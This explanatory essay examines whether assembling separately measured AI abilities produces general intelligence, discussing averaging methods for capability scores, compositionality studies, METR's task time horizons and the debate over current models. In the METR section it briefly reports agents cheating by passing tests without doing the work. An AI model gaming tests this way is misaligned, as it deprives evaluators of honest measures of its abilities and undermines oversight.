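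The history of computer vision is Clune's best evidence. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. Then they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they trained whole networks on images, and the networks learned better detectors than people had designed. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the rest of AI too. He thought this path was more likely to succeed first, but he was highly uncertain.

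In *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ott (2019) also doubted that combining the best models for each human ability would produce a mind. Researchers had turned each ability into a separate field, with its own data and competitions for improvements of half a percentage point. The fields have since moved much closer together, because the same kind of network now handles text, images and sound.

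The success of large language models partly supports Clune. People still designed the models' main pieces, including attention, but they used far fewer pieces than Clune listed and did not need a separate phase to assemble them.

End-to-end training leaves the training algorithm to handle the interactions between abilities, which works only when the training tasks require those abilities together. Training on short problems does little to teach a model to connect its planning with what it learned last month. The third difficulty also remains, because engineers cannot remove a faulty part without knowing where it is. Clune accepted that the machine would probably have inner workings that people did not understand.

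### The engine and its weakest part

If components depend on each other, a very weak one can limit the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts. An engine with excellent pistons produces no power if its fuel line is blocked. The comparison fits badly with their total score, in which strength in mathematics can make up for missing memory.

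Fares Fourati proposed a stricter method in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. It uses generalised means, a family of averages with an adjustable number p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score.

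GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The zero is for storing long-term memories. The last column below shows what would happen if that score rose to 30 and nothing else changed, a case Fourati also considers.

| Average | GPT-5's scores | With memory storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (p = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 54% |
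| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

The geometric mean is zero because anything multiplied by zero is zero. A modest improvement in memory adds three points to the ordinary mean but 54 to the geometric mean. If the engine analogy is right, the geometric mean is a better guide to what engineers should work on.

#### Where the 24% comes from

Fourati combines the averages for all values of p from −1 to 1 into one number, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati's ordinary mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than in the table above, but this hardly affects the result.

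Fourati replaces zero scores with a tiny positive number to avoid multiplying by zero. The published geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16% instead of 0%, which fits a replacement of one millionth of full marks. With one thousandth it would be about 31%, so the result depends as much on the replacement as on GPT-5's scores. The combined figure is less sensitive, and would fall from 24% to about 22% with real zeros.

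The range of p matters more. Fourati divides the area under the curve of averages by 2, the width of the range. Almost all of GPT-5's area lies between 0 and 1, because its averages are close to zero when p is negative. A range from 0 to 1 would have given about 46%, and a range from −3 to 1 about 12%. With Fourati's range, even a system with nine perfect scores and one real zero would get about 36%. The 24% is a reasonable warning about an uneven profile, but it does not mean that GPT-5 was a quarter of the way to general intelligence.

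Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because scores on the puzzles passed 80% within months, while lasting memory was still unsolved. The puzzles measure reasoning and do not show how well a system's abilities work together.

Strict averages also depend heavily on the list of components. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted storing and retrieving memories as a single ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine scores would be about 54% instead of zero. Dividing abilities more finely lowers the result. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean, because one part of that score, adaptation, is zero. A generally intelligent person with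 no sense of rhythm would also score badly under this method.

The engine analogy fits best when a task requires a component that nothing else can replace. Translating a letter does not require remembering last week, and written notes can replace some kinds of memory. But learning a job over six months requires remembering earlier weeks, and notes cannot replace that memory for skills that nobody can write down. How much the weakest component matters therefore depends on the task, so a single average cannot show it.

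### Ten parts that each work 95% of the time

Even without a very weak part, small failures can add up. Suppose a task needs ten components, each of which works 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten work is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a task needs ten components and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the system fails at about four tasks in ten, even though it looks excellent on every separate test. For the system to succeed 95% of the time, each component would have to work about 99.5% of the time. If a longer task uses each component ten times, at 95% reliability per use, the chance of completing it without a failure is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

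The assumption of independence greatly affects the result. The system succeeds 95% of the time if all ten components fail on the same difficult cases, but only 50% of the time if no two fail on the same case. Two systems with identical cognitive profiles could therefore perform very differently on whole tasks.

The calculation also assumes that every failure is final. If the system notices each failure and can retry that component once, with the same chance of success, each component fails only 0.25% of the time and the whole task succeeds 97.5% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, the task succeeds about 77% of the time. Noticing failures is one of the abilities on DeepMind's list, and it can make up for weaknesses in all the others.

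Like Hora, a system that checks its work as it goes loses only the latest piece when something fails. People rely on this constantly. They misread signs, forget why they entered a room and drop things, but they usually notice and recover before the mistake causes serious trouble. Tests of separate components rarely measure this ability to recover, because they end when the system gives its answer.

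## What happens when components work together

Tesla drivers have reported that their cars braked unexpectedly at the same spot on a highway. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that a billboard there showed a police officer holding up a stop sign. The software had apparently recognised the sign but not that it was part of an advertisement, so it would have passed a test of sign recognition alone.

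Researchers have studied these failures in small experiments that combine two or three abilities and in longer tests that give an agent hours or days of work.

### Two facts in one question

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) compiled a set of about 8,600 questions that each require two facts. One asks who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. To answer, a model has to know that Bieber was born in 1994 and that José María Olazábal won that year. They also asked for each fact separately. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-fact questions a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it knows both facts.

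The gap was about 40% for GPT-3 models of every size. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining the ones they recalled. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers had the model write out and answer the smaller questions first. GPT-3 also did much better when it assigned a high probability to both facts, so some of the failures probably came from unreliable recall.

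Newer models still have a gap when they must answer immediately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found one in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, on tasks such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word. The paper counts failures as a share of all examples, so its figures are lower than they would be by Press's definition. If a model knows both facts for 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 240 of those 600 wrong, the gap is 40% by Press's definition and 24% by this one. In some cases the researchers could detect the intermediate answer, such as the English opposite, inside the network before the final one. In others the network seemed to go straight to the final answer.

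Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on invented facts, such as whom a fictional person married and where the spouse was born. The models learned each fact but could not name the birthplace of the person's spouse unless they wrote down the spouse's name first. They did better when one of the two facts was a real one they had already learned. So a network can contain two facts and still fail to combine them until it writes down the intermediate step.

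*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed to answer a two-part question in up to 18% of cases where they had answered both parts correctly. The researchers tried to reduce such failures with three successive prompts. The model answers the first part, then answers the second part with its first answer inserted, and finally answers the whole question with both parts and its answers in view.

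Leading models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they usually go through these steps without being told to. Ryan Greenblatt found in January 2026 that recent models can often combine two or three familiar facts even without writing out the steps. The gap now mainly affects answers that models give without reasoning in writing first.

### Combining several skills

Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues designed Skill-Mix (2023) to test models on combinations of skills they are unlikely to have seen. They listed 101 language skills and 100 topics. A program picks a topic and several skills at random, and the model has to write a few sentences that show all of the skills. For example, it might have to write a passage about sword fighting that uses a metaphor, shows a self-serving bias and includes a piece of everyday physics.

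Five skills can be chosen from 101 in about 79 million ways, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives 7.9 billion combinations. Most of the models in the study could combine only two or three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was not just repeating combinations from its training data. However, other language models graded the results, and they can miss a forced metaphor or accept a skill that the text only mentions.

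Later experiments tested whether models can learn to combine skills. In 2024 some of the same researchers trained small models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models got better at combining four or five. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a small model a set of made-up functions that rearrange strings of letters. They then rewarded it for right answers to problems that used two functions in a row. The model then solved some problems with three or four functions, which it had never practised. Training it on its own correct solutions instead did not have this effect. Rewards also made the model better at combining steps in a number puzzle, if it already had the basic skills.

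However, *OMEGA* (2025), by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, found that models that practised two mathematical skills separately improved only a little on problems that needed both. The two results are compatible, because Yuan's model practised combining skills, while Sun's models mostly practised them separately. If this difference explains the results, combining skills is itself something a model has to learn, and it is missing from a list of separately trained components.

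The philosopher Raphaël Millière told Scienceline that an image generator could draw a pelican riding a bicycle but not a bicycle riding a pelican. It kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl drew the reversed scene at once, although nobody had ever asked her for it before. The generator could draw both objects, but it couldn't arrange them in a way that was probably missing from its training data.

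### Stating a concept and using it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) studied a different mismatch in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it did not.

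The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly. They report failures as a "potemkin rate", where 1 means no better than chance. The average rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. Guessing would get half the recognition questions right, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 28% of them wrong.

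Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a short exam that works for people may show very little about models if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do. The exam works for people because anyone who can answer a few well-chosen questions about a concept usually understands the rest of it.

But the paper did not give people the same tasks, and people often fail to apply concepts they can define. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Most of the models answered without a long chain of reasoning, and all of them are now old. The study is good evidence that a correct definition is a poor test of understanding in models of that period, but it does not show how common the problem is today, or that it is worse than in people.

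### Disorder inside the network

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) suspect that a system can behave correctly even when its inner workings are badly organized. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea as several unconnected pieces, and entangled if ideas that should be separate affect each other.

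Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the software made slightly changed copies. One Picbreeder network draws a skull. Changing one of its weights made the skull open its mouth, and changing another made it wink. The researchers then trained a second network in the ordinary way to draw exactly the same skull. It succeeded, but changing its weights mostly warped the picture in meaningless ways. No test of the picture could have distinguished the two networks.

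If large models are like the second network, their abilities may be hard to recombine, and new learning may damage old learning more than it should.

It is a big step from networks that draw skulls to large models, however. The second network had to draw only one picture, so its training didn't reward learning that a mouth can open. A language model trains on trillions of words, where treating related cases alike helps. The network trained on Othello moves had a usable internal picture of the board, although the one trained on taxi routes had a faulty street map. People also chose the Picbreeder pictures over many generations because they found them interesting, which may have favoured networks that vary in sensible ways. The hypothesis is plausible and worth testing, but nobody has established it for the largest models.

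### Connected modules and joint training

Information can be lost between the parts of a system, even when each part works well. Before May 2024, ChatGPT's voice mode connected three models. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Each did its job well, but the language model received only the words, so it could not detect whether the speaker was joking or crying, and it could not laugh or sing in reply. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average delay was 5.4 seconds.

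OpenAI then trained a single model, GPT-4o, on text, images and sound together, and reported an average delay of 0.32 seconds. The gain came partly from no longer using text to connect three separate models. Text was convenient, but it discarded the tone of voice, and no improvement in the middle model could have recovered it.

Joint training is not always better, however. Separately trained modules have an advantage when there is plenty of data for each part and little for the whole task. For example, a speech translation system can transcribe English speech and then translate the text into German, or it can use a single network to turn the speech directly into German text. Direct systems avoid passing on transcription errors, but for years they did worse because few recordings were paired with translations, while there were huge collections of transcribed speech and of translated text.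 Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues found in 2021 that the two approaches had become about equally good.

The same disagreement now concerns the whole of AI. In April 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that speech, images and text were "all kind of one model", adjusted slightly for each use. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI pulled back from its video generator Sora partly because it was built on different technology. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does. He wants hybrid systems made of specialised parts, and one of his favourite examples of AI is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules.

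AlphaFold 3 shows how good a specialised system can be, but it has no other abilities, so it is not evidence that specialised systems would form a general one when combined. So far, the evidence supports Brockman's view for language, sound and images. It is less clear for robots, which still often combine a planning model with a separate movement model.

### What agents add around a model

The ordinary software that turns a model into an agent, often called a scaffold or harness, usually gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and a place to keep notes. It can also start more copies of the model and give each copy part of the job, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem.

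This is assembly, since several things work together on whole tasks. But it differs from the picture of blocks because most of the added parts, such as a calculator or a folder of notes, are not mental abilities. The model has to determine when to calculate, what to write down and which notes to rely on, and it learned all of that in the same network. Engineers have therefore connected one very general component to many simple ones, which is much easier than connecting forty specialised ones.

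Running more copies of a model adds capacity for work more than new abilities. Ten copies can read ten files at once, but they have the same weights, so they may make the same mistakes. If one copy checks another's work, it may miss an error for the same reason the other made it.

People might object that an ability supplied by tools does not belong to the machine. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the machine with such an ability to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But they expect that separating a model from its tools will become impractical, because developers often keep the details secret and the parts may be inseparable. They add that the brain also has distinct systems that work together. For step 4, it is reasonable to count the tools, because the question is whether some machine can do whole tasks, provided that no person supplies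 the missing ability.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR measures how difficult a task agents can complete, using the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for some tasks instead.
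2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task.

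The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works by itself. Agents are usually several times faster when they succeed. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore reflected consistent gaps in ability that retrying would not fix.

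A typical long task for METR is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Long tasks require planning, memory, reasoning and recovery from errors together, so they test step 4 much more directly than a profile of separate scores does.

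| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from a note by METR (2026) on the method's limits, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months thought that forecast much too conservative. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figure for Mythos Preview and explains that the intervals are so wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

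METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figure are estimates, so "a week" is a rough description of what models can do.

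#### How far to trust the figures

Two statistical studies indicate that progress is fast but that the hours should not be taken literally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the usual method ignores how often people fail.

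Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore do not always mean equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents also sometimes cheat, for instance by finding a way to pass a test without doing the work. METR looks for this and rescores the attempts, but in June 2026 it could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

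The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The people who set the times were new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might finish it much sooner.

### Work that other people have to accept

The largest whole task on record in this area may be the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. All the pieces had to work together, so a model good only at isolated exercises could not have succeeded.

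However, porting a program is unusually well suited to AI. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and tests can compare the two. Copies of a model can also do much of the work in parallel by translating different files. Sumner and others had already spent years deciding what Bun should be.

Code that passes its tests may still not be ready to use. In August 2025 METR examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 programming tasks from real projects. The model passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but all of its changes needed further work because of missing tests, missing documentation or untidy code. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the main version. On *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic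 published in November. That is far better than 0 out of 18, though the tests differ and the score is still only about half of the maximum.

AI companies have begun to report how well agents do their employees' tasks, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) did in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs finished models. A success rate of 46% puts the 50% horizon for this work at a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

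The gap is wider for reliable work. Agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, according to Naam's calculations from the companies' data. Some of the gap may exist because employees give agents tasks that are impossible or badly explained, though coping with badly explained tasks is a large part of most jobs.

Epoch AI found something similar outside the AI companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index it uses to combine benchmarks.

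Models show signs of progress even on tasks that need judgement. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The evidence supports a moderate version of step 4. Abilities already work together well over long stretches when the goal is clear and the system can check its progress, but much less well when it has to work out what a good result would be.

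### Do current models already have general intelligence?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are already generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and point out that no one person can do all of them either.

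Johnson, writing for the university, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy, including the 2025 Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal in an academic olympiad and doctorate-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought leading models had reached the lower two levels, and that nobody should demand the third of a machine when very few people achieve it. The mathematical results later in 2026 strengthen that part of their case.

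They also argue that intelligence does not require many human traits. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so movement is not necessary. People have false memories, so confabulation does not rule out intelligence. Neither does slow learning, since a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one. Models do not set their own goals, but neither would an Oracle of Delphi that only answered questions, and it would still be intelligent.

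Philosophers replied to the *Nature* piece in comments on the Daily Nous article *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Martin Peterson found the piece convincing, but most of the others did not. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition, first measuring general intelligence by what people can do, then calling it a bias to include physical tasks because people can do them. Will Conner thought they had dismissed autonomy too quickly. On one plausible view, general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, which an oracle that only answers questions cannot do.

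Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. An enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and a program that looked up its replies there would not be intelligent. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build such a table, but the example shows that how a system produces its answers can matter. When a person answers well, observers can reasonably assume that a mind like their own produced the answer, but that assumption is weaker for a machine with a very different history.

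Kenny Easwaran questioned whether people have *general* intelligence at all. Turing's universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine, but intelligence also depends on speed and on fitting the situation, and there may be no universal intelligence.

Chen and colleagues make a good case that current models have broad and flexible abilities, and that critics often demand more of machines than of people. Their argument about learning is weaker. The chess master who needed ten years can still learn a new opening next week and remember it next year. A model with fixed weights cannot do this without notes, and if general intelligence includes learning new tasks, the model lacks a required ability and is not just slow at it. David Krueger, who leads the organisation Evitable, told Scienceline that current systems do not stay as coherent as people over long periods. Even if Chen and colleagues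 are right, they have not shown that these models are humanlike, because they deliberately set aside the human balance of abilities.

### What researchers expect of current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. It received 475 replies, about two thirds from people at universities and about a fifth from people in company research. It asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Of those who answered that question, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

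This is strong evidence that most of these researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but the survey had no question about whether AGI is possible. Someone who expected a new learning method to produce AGI within ten years would also have answered "unlikely". People who reply to such surveys may also differ from those who don't, and few of them work at the companies that train the largest models.

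The wording is also dated. In early 2025, models that reason in steps had only just appeared, and nobody had used one to port a large program or prove a famous conjecture. The term "current approach" was also unclear. A model that keeps notes, runs copies of itself and trains by reinforcement learning on long tasks could count as either a scaled-up version of the old method or a new one, so two researchers who expect the same future could give opposite answers.
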